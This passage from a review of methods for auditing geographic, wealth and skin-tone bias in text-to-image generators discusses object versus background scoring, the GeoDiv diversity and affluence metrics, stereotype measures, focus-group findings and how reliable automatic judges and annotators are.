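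Newer generators learn partly from long, machine-written captions, so "car in Africa" may be an unusually vague prompt for them. That vagueness could make them tend to draw one average African car. But vague prompts would have this effect for every region, so they can't by themselves explain why Africa fares worse than Europe.

### Scoring the object and the background separately

*Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called Decomposed-DIG to evaluate objects and backgrounds separately, since a low score for "car in Africa" could come from the car or from the desert behind it. A segmentation program outlined the object in each real and generated image. A vision transformer, which processes an image as small square patches, then computed one set of features from the object's patches and another from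 the remaining patches. The segmentation program often failed on cleaning equipment, hand soap and light fixtures, so the researchers excluded them, leaving 24 of *DIG In*'s 27 objects.

They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts that named a region:

| | Average of regions | Worst region |
|---|---|---|
| Object precision | 61.7% | 56.4% |
| Background precision | 48.1% | 36.3% |
| Object coverage | 37.7% | 35.2% |
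| Background coverage | 38.3% | 27.8% |

Average coverage was almost the same for objects and backgrounds, but background coverage varied more by region. It was twice as high in Southeast Asia, the best region, as in Africa, the worst. For objects, coverage in the best region was only 1.2 times that in the worst. Sureddy and colleagues summarise the regional disparities as 1.7 times larger for backgrounds than for objects.

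The method also identifies what the generated images lack. When objects and backgrounds were compared separately, some real photographs from Africa had a generated match for the object but not for the background, such as those of a car and a bag in front of plain grey concrete. Others, such as those of red sedans, had a match only for the background. The researchers checked all the generated African cars and found no red sedans, and more than 90% of the cars were dirty and rusty. The generated images for Europe had different errors, with cooking pots outdoors against brick walls or on stony ground.

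Africa's background precision was still high, for the same reason as Generator A's. A few real African photographs show plain, sandy surroundings, and some of these had more than 50 generated backgrounds inside their spheres. An auditor who looked only at precision would have concluded that the model draws African backgrounds realistically.

Sureddy and colleagues then changed "bag in Europe" to "European bag", because the first wording could be read as a request to show the place. Coverage of backgrounds rose from 27.8% to 42.3% in the worst region and from 38.3% to 46.1% on average, with little change in the other scores. The new backgrounds tended to be plainer. GeoDE's photographs are close-ups, so some of the gain may come from matching their style rather than showing Africa better.

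The separation of object from background is also imperfect, because if the program finds no object in a generated picture, the whole picture counts as background. A model that omits the object more often for some regions could therefore get a different background score for those regions for that reason alone.

### What the comparison takes for granted

The scores depend on how well the reference photographs represent each region. Naming the region in the prompt lowered the scores for Africa when GeoDE was the reference but raised them when Dollar Street was. Hall and colleagues attribute the reversal to Dollar Street's poorer homes and more prominent surroundings, which look more like the stereotypes in the generated images. Because GeoDE defines stoves narrowly, for example, a generated charcoal stove counts as unrealistic even where many families cook on one.

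Hall and colleagues respond that two independently collected datasets give sensible results once one considers whom each represents. This is reasonable, but it means that a single score can't show whether a generated image makes Africa look too poor, only whether it looks poorer than the photographs in GeoDE or closer to those in Dollar Street. A larger reference set with a known mix of incomes would help. Lacking one, Basu and colleagues used no reference photographs in *GeoDiv*.

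The method also needs features that work equally well for images from every region. Inception's features may not, because the network was trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are heavily American. If the features barely distinguish a clay stove from a metal one, a generator that draws only metal stoves will score as if it drew both, and the regional gap will look too small. If an unfamiliar but unimportant detail changes the features a lot, the gap may look too large.

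One remedy is to repeat the test with other features. According to Dall'Asen and colleagues, DINOv2 agrees better with human judgements of similarity than Inception does. Africa still came last with DINOv2, but its coverage was 26% below the regional average, compared with 15% below with Inception. Its precision was 18% below with both. The two sets of pictures may have come from slightly different settings, so the features may not account for the whole difference in coverage. DINOv2 also recognises household objects less accurately in Africa than in Europe, so it isn't neutral between regions either.

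Finally, the method gives higher scores to pictures that resemble ordinary people's photographs, but many users want something else. A poster designer may prefer a newer model's polished lighting, even though it can lower the precision score. Resemblance to such photographs matters more when the pictures are meant to inform people about a place or to train other models. Dall'Asen and colleagues trained classifiers on 1.3 million generated images and tested them on real ImageNet photographs. Classifiers trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 47.7% accuracy, while those trained on pictures from the newer 3.5 Medium, which generally makes better-looking images, reached only 37.8%.

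## Scoring wealth, upkeep and stereotypes in generated images

Auditors can also score generated images without reference photographs, for example by rating how wealthy each scene looks. They then need another standard for judging whether the scores are too low or too similar.

### How GeoDiv works

For *GeoDiv*, Basu and colleagues generated 160,000 pictures with four open models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5, and FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs. The prompts had the form "a photo of a car in Nigeria" and paired each of 16 countries with each of ten subjects: backyards, bags, cars, chairs, cooking pots, dogs, houses, plates of food, shopfronts and stoves. Each model generated 250 pictures for each pair.

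Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, acted as the visual question answering (VQA) judge. It rated every image from 1 to 5 for affluence (impoverished to luxurious) and for maintenance (severely damaged to excellent). Affluence refers to the whole scene and maintenance to the object. For example, a Nigerian clay pot on muddy ground got 1 for affluence and 4 for maintenance. An Egyptian luxury sports car got 5 for affluence but 2 for maintenance because it had dust on its bonnet.

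The judge also answered multiple-choice questions about appearance, such as whether a house has a flat or a sloped roof. Language models wrote these questions, with a separate list for each object and a shared list for backgrounds. To discourage guessing, the judge first checked whether the feature was visible and could answer "none of the above".

For each question, the diversity score measures how evenly the answers are spread:

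$$D = \frac{e^{H} - 1}{K - 1}, \qquad H = -\sum_{a=1}^{K} p_a \ln p_a$$

K is the number of possible answers and $p_a$ is the share of pictures with answer a. H is the entropy, which grows as the answers become more evenly spread, and $e^H$ is the effective number of answers. The score is 0 if every picture gets the same answer and 1 if all K answers are equally common.

The question about roads has four possible answers: a paved road, a dirt or gravel road, natural ground, and a tiled or courtyard surface. For the Nigerian cars, 77% of the roads were dirt or gravel. Suppose the other three answers made up 10%, 8% and 5%, and each picture got one answer. Then H = 0.201 + 0.230 + 0.202 + 0.150 = 0.783, and $e^H$ is about 2.19. The diversity score is (2.19 − 1) / 3, or about 0.40. The Nigerian pictures would have about as much variety as a set with 2.2 equally common kinds of road.

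The images of American cars, 85% of which show paved roads, would score even lower, about 0.26 if the remaining 15% were divided in the same proportions. The formula ignores which answer dominates, so a set with 77% paved roads could also score 0.40. Anyone who objects to the dirt roads in the Nigerian images has to look at the shares themselves or the average affluence ratings.

### Poor countries, rich countries and polished pictures

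The generated images depicted India, Nigeria and Colombia as the poorest, with average scores of 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for maintenance. They depicted Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom as the richest, with averages of 3.53 and 4.30. The model used can affect the scores more than the country depicted. For Nigerian houses, average affluence was 1.74 with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 2.18 with version 3 and 4.15 with FLUX.1. This range is about twice the affluence gap between the two groups of countries.

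FLUX.1 made nearly everything look new. Its images averaged 3.82 for affluence and 4.73 for maintenance across all countries and objects, and its houses in Nigeria, India, Britain and the United States all scored above 4 for affluence. The houses were typically large, with porches and neat lawns, much like those in an American suburb. These pictures avoid the stereotype of poverty, but they are no more useful to someone who wants a picture of an ordinary street in Lagos.

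| Diversity score | Object | Background | Average of all four measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The last column also includes diversity in affluence and maintenance. Basu and colleagues conclude that newer models tend to be less diverse, and FLUX.1 has the lowest average. Its objects and backgrounds varied slightly more than those of Stable Diffusion 3.5, but it comes last because it scored only 0.15 for diversity in maintenance, compared with an average of 0.34 for the four models. It is debatable whether low diversity in maintenance is a fault, since most people who ask for a picture of a chair want one in good condition.

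The generators also put household objects in odd places. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew 99% of its cooking pots and 99% of its chairs outdoors, compared with 4% of the pots and 12% of the chairs in GeoDE's photographs. These figures combine all the countries, so the pattern isn't specific to poor ones. Including "in Nigeria" in the prompt may have made the model show the country as well as the object, as seemed to happen with the bags that Sureddy and colleagues tested. A pot on bare ground probably looks poorer than the same pot in a kitchen, so the prompt's wording may have lowered some of the affluence ratings.

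### Whether a low score shows bias

Nigeria is poorer than Japan, so even accurate images of the two countries would give Nigeria a lower average score for affluence. The gap of 1.22 points is therefore not by itself evidence of bias. Colombia's images give stronger reason to suspect bias, because they looked poorer than those of the Philippines even though Colombia's income per person is well above that of the Philippines.

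The affluence scale also partly measures upkeep. The instructions for human raters describe level 1 in terms of decay, dirt and disrepair, and level 3 as clean, functional spaces. A poor family's tidy home could therefore get a 3, while a neglected home in a richer area might get a 2, so it is hard to tell whether a low rating reflects poverty or poor upkeep.

Basu and colleagues' ideal for diversity in affluence is, in effect, an even spread over the five levels. To reach a perfect score, a generator would have to make one in five Nigerian houses luxurious and one in five Japanese houses impoverished. If 10% of a country's houses looked like level 2, 70% like level 3 and 20% like level 4, a generator that matched these shares exactly would score 0.31, slightly below the four models' average of about 0.35. The score is therefore a poor test of accuracy, though an even spread makes sense for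 a designer who wants a choice of pictures.

Real photographs don't meet this ideal either. GeoDE's photographs scored much higher than the generated pictures for diversity in maintenance (0.61) and objects (0.60), but about the same for affluence. Perhaps its contributors had similar incomes, or close-ups of objects reveal little about wealth, or the judge rarely gives scores at the ends of the scale. Whatever the reason, a score of about 0.35 for affluence doesn't show that a generator's pictures are less varied than real photographs.

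The comparison with GeoDE is also rough. GeoDE lacks two of the 16 countries (India and the United States) and has fewer than 100 photographs for most country-object pairs in the other 14. Basu and colleagues found that the scores stabilize at about 100 to 150 images, and small sets tend to make diversity look slightly too low.

To test the generated images for accuracy, an auditor would need to compare them with actual incomes. Household surveys could supply the share of families at each income level in a country. The same judge could rate real photographs of homes with known incomes, such as those in Dollar Street, to show what rating a typical home at each level receives. Because Dollar Street has so few homes per country, the auditor would probably have to pool several similar countries.

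An invented example shows how the two would combine. Suppose 50% of Nigerian families are poor, 35% have middle incomes and 15% are well off, and the judge gives photographs of their houses average ratings of 1.8, 2.8 and 4.0. An accurate set of pictures would then average

$$0.50 \times 1.8 + 0.35 \times 2.8 + 0.15 \times 4.0 = 2.48$$

| Nigerian houses from | Measured affluence | Difference from the invented 2.48 |
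|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.74 | 0.74 too poor |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2.18 | 0.30 too poor |
| FLUX.1 | 4.15 | 1.67 too rich |

With these numbers, FLUX.1 would be the least accurate of the three, although its pictures look the most flattering. The auditor should also compare the whole distribution, because a generator could match the average by making every house look the same.

The right comparison also depends on the object. Families with cars are richer than average, so pictures of cars should look richer than pictures of cooking pots. Even if most of a country's roads were unpaved, most of its cars could be on paved ones, because traffic concentrates on main roads and in cities.

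### Measuring stereotypes against real shares

Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, build this kind of comparison into their definition of a stereotype. For an attribute A (such as a beard) and a group C (such as Iranians), their score is

$$\Psi = \max\big(0,\; P(A \mid \text{generated pictures}, C) - P^*(A \mid C)\big)$$

where $P^*$ is the real share, taken from a census or online sources. If 80% of the generated Iranians had beards and the real share was 50%, the score would be 0.30. If only 20% had beards, the score would be 0. The pictures would still be inaccurate, but they wouldn't exaggerate the stereotype. By this definition, FLUX.1's wealthy Nigerian houses would probably score 0 for a stereotype of poverty.

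Counting the pictures that show the attribute would be a better way to repeat the test than using the printed formula for P. The formula multiplies the probabilities for individual pictures, which pushes the result towards 0 or 1. If a classifier gave a beard a probability of 90% in 60 pictures and 10% in the other 40, the formula would return almost exactly 100%.

Dehdashtian and colleagues found widespread stereotypes in newer generators, including FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, and these were worse for nationalities with a smaller presence on the internet. They measured variety separately, because a model could get the share of male doctors right while drawing the same man and the same woman repeatedly. Models with weaker stereotypes produced less varied images.

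The method depends on good figures for the real shares. An auditor can easily look up how many American doctors are men, but would find it much harder to learn how many Iranians wear turbans or how many Nigerian houses look run-down.

### Four complaints that need different tests

People may object that a set of pictures is inaccurate, overgeneralises, is offensive or leaves something out. Each complaint can be justified when the others are not. For example, one picture of a slum in Mumbai may be accurate, but a hundred of them would suggest that the whole city is a slum.

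| Complaint | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | Dirt roads are more common in the pictures than in the country | Compare the shares with surveys or a census |
| Overgeneralisation | Every Pakistani woman wears a headscarf | Generate many pictures and measure their variety |
| Offence | A community always looks dirty | Ask members of that community |
| Erasure | A minority's festivals never appear | List what should appear, with local help, and look for it |

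Researchers usually discuss stereotyping, demeaning and erasing groups as representational harms, meaning harms from how a system portrays people. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) defines stereotyping as oversimplified beliefs that reproduce harmful social hierarchies. Demeaning a group means presenting it as having lower status or deserving less respect, and erasing it means failing to recognise its people, attributes or artefacts. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) uses the less accurate labelling of objects from the Global South as an example of erasure, so the recognition gap can count as a representational harm.

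Erasure is particularly easy to miss with averages. If a group makes up 2% of a country's population and never appears in the pictures, its share is off by only two percentage points. OASIS would score this as 0, because nothing about the group is overrepresented. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) recommends checking whether groups are covered at all, regardless of their size.

### Starting from a list of stereotypes

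*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) builds on SeeGULL, a collection of written stereotypes about nationalities. Annotators picked 385 attributes that a picture can show, such as "sombrero", and excluded ones such as "kind". The researchers then used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 15 pictures of a person for each of 135 nationalities. Three annotators checked each picture for the stereotypes about that nationality and for an equal number of random attributes.

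On average, the stereotypical attributes were three times as likely to appear as the random ones. For Nigerians, they were 27 times as likely. For Swedes and Togolese, among others, the ratio was infinite because no random attributes appeared, so the ratios for individual countries are not very reliable. When annotators checked pictures of Bangladeshis for the attribute "poor", they saw it about half the time.

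A ratio above 1 also doesn't prove that the pictures are inaccurate. SeeGULL's entries for Sudanese people include "dark", and an accurate set of pictures would show that attribute more often than a random one such as "champagne". The list limits what the test can find, because it has 63 visual attributes for Australians but only one for each of about 30 other nationalities, including Omanis and Mongolians.

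Jha and colleagues estimated how offensive the pictures were by combining how often each stereotype appeared with its offensiveness rating in SeeGULL. Pictures of people from Africa, South America and South-East Asia scored as more offensive overall. The scores didn't follow wealth closely, since pictures of Albanians and Uruguayans were among the most offensive and pictures of Nepalese people among the least. The ratings apply to words rather than to the pictures themselves, and the annotators all lived in the United States, though they identified with various nationalities. The people portrayed might judge the pictures differently.

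The researchers also asked for pictures of people who did not fit the stereotype. Pictures of "a rich Bangladeshi person" looked much like those of "a poor Bangladeshi person", while pictures of rich and poor Swiss people looked clearly different. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default picture was more similar to the stereotypical pictures than to the non-stereotypical ones. Some of that difference may come from the wording of the prompts, because an unrelated attribute can add an unusual object that makes a picture less like the default. The Bangladeshi and Swiss examples are more convincing because they use the same two adjectives. If rich and poor people look the same in the pictures, a user can't correct the stereotype by asking for someone rich.

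### What people from South Asia noticed

Checking images against a list of stereotypes finds only the problems someone thought to list. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, instead held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. The participants suggested subjects for prompts, and the researchers ran 120 prompts through four generators. Each participant then commented on the images from four or five of the prompts.

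Participants often complained about the poverty in the images. A Pakistani participant had hoped for old frescoes and woodwork in Peshawar but got a dusty street with a few rickshaws. Another said the pictures of Pakistani cities showed old open markets and none of the modern shopping areas. An Indian participant complained that the homes of the Adivasi, India's indigenous peoples, looked dirty when they are actually clean, "even if there is poverty". GeoDiv's affluence scale is poorly suited to this last complaint, because cleaner homes could be rated more affluent even if they looked no richer.

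Participants also noticed problems that most automated tests would miss. Pictures of Bangladesh's Language Day contained Hindi text, although the day celebrates Bengali. Men in pictures of the country's war of independence wore turbans, which one participant associated with the Indian army. A Dalit participant, from the group at the bottom of the Hindu caste hierarchy, said that pictures of Dalit life showed hardship but none of the community's songs or dances. A prompt for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali produced a picture of an upper-caste celebration.

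Pakistani participants had no objection to headscarves as such, especially in pictures of religious festivals. They objected because headscarves appeared constantly.

Qadri and colleagues do not present their study as a systematic evaluation. Each participant saw only four pictures per prompt, which is too few to estimate how often a problem occurs. All the participants spoke English, and many probably came from richer, urban parts of society. People in rural Pakistan might be less bothered by a dusty street or have other complaints. The generators date from around 2022. The study is most useful for deciding what to measure in newer generators.

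### Six countries and repeated edits

Some of these complaints reappear in *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues' study of newer open models, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The study tested five generators on China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. The prompts covered 36 subjects, from houses to brides and grooms, and each asked for a traditional version, a modern version or specified neither.

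The researchers grouped similar pictures into clusters and compared how each country's pictures were distributed among them. Pictures with no country named were closest to the American ones, with a similarity of 0.892. Chinese and Korean pictures were almost as close to each other (0.888), followed by Kenyan and Nigerian ones (0.864). This supports other studies' finding that models default to American images, though the comparison again included no European country.

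American pictures and those with no country named also looked modern in all five models. Kenyan pictures tended to look traditional in only one model, and the results for the other countries were mixed. One of Qadri and colleagues' participants had complained of "seeing pictures [from] 50 years back". That problem seems less consistent in these newer models, though Pakistan was not among the countries tested.

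Seo and colleagues then asked image-editing models to change a picture five times in a row, each time to represent the same country better. Raters from that country gave the pictures lower scores as the edits continued. The scores averaged image quality and cultural representation, so some of the decline may reflect damage from repeated editing. When the researchers asked for a picture in the style of another country, the models often changed the colours or added a flag. The models also tended to turn pictures for countries other than the United States into drawings or paintings, while the American ones remained photographic.

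### Income words and skin colour

The prompts in the tests so far named a place or nationality. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, varied income instead. They asked three commercial generators for ID-card portraits of people in 210 occupations, each "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then rated the skin tone in 2,515 usable portraits on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

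| Generator | Average tone, high income | Average tone, low income | Light tones (1 to 5), high income | Light tones (1 to 5), low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Image mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 97.9% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 100% | 83.7% |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 91.4% | 65.0% |

Every generator drew darker skin for people from low-income families. The same occupations appeared in both groups, so a different mix of jobs can't explain the difference. It was slightly smaller when the prompt specified a neutral expression and a plain background, but the reduction could have been due to chance.

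GPT-5 mini's skin-tone ratings of real photographs were off by an average of 0.93 steps. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel out over hundreds of portraits, but a systematic error would not. For example, the low-income portraits might have had dimmer lighting, which the model could have rated as darker skin. Prompt revision may also have contributed.

Maurya and colleagues used income words in every prompt, so their results don't show whether "high income" lightens the default skin tone, "low income" darkens it, or both. Even the low-income portraits mostly showed people with light skin, which suggests that the default is fairly light.

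The income words may also have changed which country the generators depicted. The prompts named no country, although a few job titles were local, such as "boda boda driver", an East African term for a motorcycle taxi driver. A generator could associate a low-income family with India or Nigeria and draw someone from there, or it could associate poverty with darker skin within any one country. An auditor could separate these explanations by naming the country in every prompt and changing only the family's income.

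## Testing the metrics and the annotators

Most of the scores for generated images so far came from other models. Auditors used CLIP to check whether the requested object was present, Inception or DINOv2 to judge which images were similar, and Gemini to rate how wealthy the images looked. CLIP and DINOv2 both do worse on photographs from poorer homes, so auditors are measuring geographic gaps with models that have similar gaps.

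If s is the score that a set of pictures deserves and b is the judge's average error on it, the measured difference between regions A and B is

$$(s_A + b_A) - (s_B + b_B) = (s_A - s_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

A scoring error that grows as scenes look poorer can create a gap between two equally good sets of pictures or hide a real gap, whereas an error that is the same everywhere cancels out when scores are compared. For example, if a generator drew the same American kitchen for every country, a judge that learned what kitchens look like from American pictures could give it a high score everywhere.

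### How a faithful picture can lose

Suppose a user asks for a kitchen in a village in Malawi, and the system draws two pictures. One shows a wood fire on a clay floor, which is what the user had in mind. The other shows a fitted kitchen with a gas hob, half hidden behind a door. The system keeps the picture with the higher CLIP score for the word "kitchen". All the numbers are invented:

| Picture | Score without bias | CLIP's shortfall for poor-looking scenes | Actual score |
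|---|---|---|---|
| Wood fire on a clay floor | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Fitted kitchen, half hidden | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The system discards the better picture. A shortfall of 0.03 is slightly more than the 0.023 difference Nwatu and colleagues measured between CLIP's average scores for the poorest and richest homes. Part of that difference comes from photographs that don't match their labels and should score low, so CLIP's real error may be smaller.

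The same bias affects average scores. Suppose one generator drew half its kitchens in poor homes and half in rich homes, while another drew only kitchens in rich homes. The first would have an average CLIP score 0.015 lower, even if every picture were equally good, so a developer who chose between them by CLIP score would pick the second.

A pass mark can reduce the problem. If the system only required a score of at least 0.21, both pictures would pass and the user could choose between them. At 0.25, only the fitted kitchen would pass. An auditor could first score real photographs of both kinds of kitchen to see how large the bias is and where to set the mark.

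### Asking people in three regions

Researchers usually check automatic scores against human judgments. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, collected more than 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The pictures showed bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and shopfronts. Some were GeoDE photographs, and the rest came from two paid generators. One was a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The other builds its pictures from CLIP image vectors, so CLIP scores for those pictures are not fully independent of the generator.

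In one task, annotators saw a reference picture and two others. They chose which of the two showed an object more similar to the one in the reference, and which was more appealing. In another task, they saw a single picture and marked every region the object could be from, then did the same for the background. In both tasks, they also said whether the requested object was present. One person in each region annotated each of the 15,300 triplets and 6,600 single pictures, for a total of 65,700 annotations. Quality checks removed roughly a tenth of these.

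The annotations that remained came from only 60 people. Twenty lived in Egypt, Nigeria or South Africa, 17 in four European countries, and 23 in Indonesia, the Philippines or Thailand. If one person's answers to a question have a correlation of 0.1 across pictures, 20 annotators provide the equivalent of at most 200 independent answers, however many pictures they see. Each picture had one annotator per region, so patterns across many pictures are more reliable than a disagreement about a single picture, which could be personal rather than regional.

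People recognised real photographs from their own region as representative more often than outsiders did. They tended to accept pictures with few regional features, such as a bag without a pattern or a car on an ordinary street. Outsiders were more likely to accept stereotypes, including rural scenes with rudimentary infrastructure for Africa and Southeast Asia, and meat with potatoes for Europe.

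Twenty-three annotators also explained how they decided. One in Europe wrote that "houses were not developed" in Africa, and one in Southeast Asia identified Europe by looking for places that were "classy or elegant". Some searched Google for similar pictures, which brings the web's geographic skew into the human annotations as well.

Annotators in different regions agreed less about appeal than about similarity, and least about the appeal of European pictures. They tended to prefer new, colourful objects to rusty cars and dull pots. A developer who tunes a generator to please such raters may therefore push it towards the polished, wealthy look of FLUX.1's houses.

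Annotators differed less over whether the object was present. But annotators in Southeast Asia did not recognise some generated Southeast Asian shopfronts as shopfronts, although outsiders did. Some annotators also disagreed with GeoDE's contributors from their own region about what counts as a cooking pot. Hall and colleagues excluded annotators who identified fewer than 90% of GeoDE's objects correctly. This removes careless work, but it may also remove people who define a cooking pot differently and make annotators seem to agree more than they do.

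### Where automatic scores matched people

Hall and colleagues found that a threshold on the CLIP score for an object's name was a good test of whether the object was in the picture. The best threshold was 0.21 for GeoDE and the CLIP-based generator, and 0.25 for Stable Diffusion. The score worked equally well wherever the annotators lived. These results don't rule out a bias against poorer homes, because GeoDE's photographs are clear and well lit and have no income labels.

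The CLIP score for a region's name did much worse. It could be 2 to 5 points (presumably hundredths) higher for generated, heavily stereotyped pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia than for generated pictures of Europe or for real photographs. CLIP can therefore err in opposite directions depending on the text. It tends to score a poor-looking kitchen too low for "kitchen" and a stereotypically poor scene too high for "Africa". For "kitchen in Africa", it is hard to predict which error would be larger.

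A related failure appears in *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of stories that models wrote for different cultures. Its CLIP-based analysis found a four- to fivefold difference that contradicted the human scores.

To test judgements of similarity, Hall and colleagues calculated how much closer one picture was to the reference than the other:

$$d = \lVert f(x_{\text{ref}}) - f(x_{\text{far}})\rVert^2 - \lVert f(x_{\text{ref}}) - f(x_{\text{close}})\rVert^2$$

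Here f gives a picture's features. When d was near zero, people chose the closer picture only about half the time, no better than chance. When d was large, they almost always chose it. CLIP's and DINOv2's features matched people's choices much better than Inception's did, regardless of the region pictured or where the annotator lived. This is some reassurance about precision and coverage scores that use CLIP or DINOv2 features, and a reason to trust scores that use Inception less. But the test covered only six objects, and people may agree more about how similar two bags are than about how similar a clay stove is to a metal one.

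Hall and colleagues recommend using the newer features, setting a pass mark for the object score, and avoiding the region score or using it with caution. They also want annotators from both inside and outside the region, because comparing their answers can reveal stereotypes. For example, a picture of Africa that Europeans accept and Africans reject probably reflects a stereotype. The instructions should tell annotators whether to apply a fixed definition or their own view, and whether they may look things up.

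They also advise against deciding by majority vote. In their own study, two of the three annotators for every picture of Africa lived elsewhere, so a majority vote would let those two overrule the one who lived in Africa.

### Checking a VQA judge

In *GeoDiv*, Basu and colleagues tested their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against three crowdworkers on 240 questions about the appearance of objects and backgrounds in generated pictures. Gemini agreed with the crowdworkers' majority answer 86% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-4o and 81% for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. Pairs of crowdworkers agreed with each other 87% of the time on objects and 80% on backgrounds, so some of Gemini's apparent errors were probably on questions that people also disagree on.

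A judge with 86% accuracy can still be far off on a single result. Gemini found dirt or gravel roads in 77% of the pictures of Nigerian cars. If 14% of its answers about these pictures were wrong, the true share could be anywhere from 63%, if every error mistook another surface for dirt or gravel, to 91%, if every error missed a dirt or gravel road. If Gemini made errors at the same rate on both kinds of road, the true share would be about 88%, and the stereotype would be stronger than reported. The published accuracy combines all 16 countries, and an even split would give each country only 15 questions, too few to show whether Gemini does worse on pictures of Nigeria.

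Basu and colleagues recruited three people in each of 14 countries to rate 40 pictures of their own country from 1 to 5 for affluence and maintenance. They compared the average ratings with Gemini's using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the pictures in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation with Gemini averaged 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance. The correlation among the raters was 0.61 for both.

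For affluence, the correlation ranged from 0.62 in Egypt to 0.90 in Mexico. Pictures that look equally wealthy are hard for anyone to rank, which can lower the correlation even when the judge is good and may explain Britain's 0.67. Nigeria and Turkey are missing because no participants were available there. Gemini rated the pictures for Nigeria and two other countries as the poorest, so its ratings were not checked in one of the places where they matter most.

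A rank correlation also can't detect a judge that rates a whole country too low. If Indian raters gave five houses 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and Gemini gave them 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though Gemini rated every house one level lower. *GeoDiv*'s comparison of average wealth between countries depends on these levels. The human ratings may not be comparable between countries either, because an Indian and a Japanese rater could have different ideas of "moderate affluence". Asking people in several countries to rate the same pictures would show how much their scales differ.

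Basu and colleagues also checked that the results were stable. Rewording the judge's instructions changed the diversity scores for wealth and upkeep by at most 0.03. When they replaced Gemini with Qwen2.5-VL, the new diversity scores had an average correlation of 0.83 with the originals. The results therefore don't depend on one wording or one company's model, but two models trained on similar web data could easily share the same mistakes.

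Gemini did much worse at rating how strongly a picture reflected local culture, with an average correlation of only 0.41. In the six countries where it agreed with people best, it gave GeoDE's photographs an average of 1.87 out of 5 and Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures 3.28. Real bags and stoves apparently look less distinctive than the generated ones. A developer who tried to maximise this score would make the pictures less like real photographs and closer to what outsiders expect.

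### Looking rich and being rich

A judge can agree with people about how wealthy a scene looks while both are wrong about the people who live there. *CityLens* tests whether models can estimate actual conditions. It gave 17 vision-language models a satellite image and ten street photographs of each area, and compared their estimates with official or published data. The score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

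where $y_i$ is the true value for area i, $\hat{y}_i$ is the estimate and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the true values. A perfect set of estimates scores 1, and giving the average every time scores 0. Worse estimates score below 0.

When the models had to give a number directly, most scores were close to zero or negative, and the answers often clustered around the city average. The models were more useful when they only rated 13 visible features, such as trees and façades, and a simple regression turned those ratings into an estimate. With this method, all but one model scored between 0.36 and 0.52 for economic output (GDP).

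The results varied greatly between cities. When one model, Gemma 3, was tested, its score for GDP was above 0.43 in Shanghai, San Francisco and São Paulo, but near or below zero in Mumbai and Moscow. Cities in the Global North scored 0.399, compared with 0.168 for those in the Global South. *CityLens* suggests that rich and poor people in Mumbai and Moscow may live too close together for street scenes to reveal an area's output, or that the photographs there are worse. The GDP figures are estimates for one-kilometre squares, so errors in them could also lower the scores. GDP also measures what an area produces rather than what its households can spend, so an office district can have a high GDP but few residents.

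The photographs contain more information than the standard models extract. Three models with extra training on similar data scored between 0.56 and 0.63 for GDP when they gave the number directly. Street photographs were much more useful than satellite images, and estimates of house prices improved as the number of photographs increased. The last result is a problem for audits like *GeoDiv*, whose judge rates one picture at a time.

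*CityLens* reports that when Gemma 3 estimated the mental health of a coastal area, it focused on a few old, modest houses and overlooked the upscale apartments by the beach. In an audit of wealth, a judge that made the same error would rate mixed neighbourhoods as poorer than they are.

### Who the annotators are

DeVries and colleagues used only annotators in the United States, citing "external constraints". They concluded from a qualitative check that this mattered little, but published no figures. Their view is plausible because the annotators only had to match answers to a known label. It also fits Gustafson and colleagues' finding that people from a photograph's region rejected Dollar Street's disputed labels about as often as outsiders did. A direct test would be to ask people in Nepal and Burkina Faso to judge a sample of the same answers.

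An American team can reasonably judge whether a photograph shows soap. The annotators' location matters more when they judge whether a generated street is typical of Lagos. An American team is a poor choice for that task because local raters can notice errors that outsiders miss, as the participants in Qadri and colleagues' focus groups did.

Local people also disagree with each other. Someone who has seen too many pictures of African villages may reject an accurate one, while someone who lives in a village may be glad to see it. Others may prefer a flattering picture to a typical one. An average rating of 3 could mean that everyone found the picture acceptable, or that half loved it and half found it insulting.

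People in a capital may know little about life in the rest of the country. In an invented country, 20% of people live in the capital, where 90% of them have a paved road outside their home. Elsewhere, only 30% do. The national share is

$$0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.30 = 0.42$$

Raters from the capital would probably think that a set of pictures with 42% paved roads made their country look too poor, and that one with 85% looked about right. Recruiting more of them would make their estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. Villagers could make the opposite mistake about the capital.

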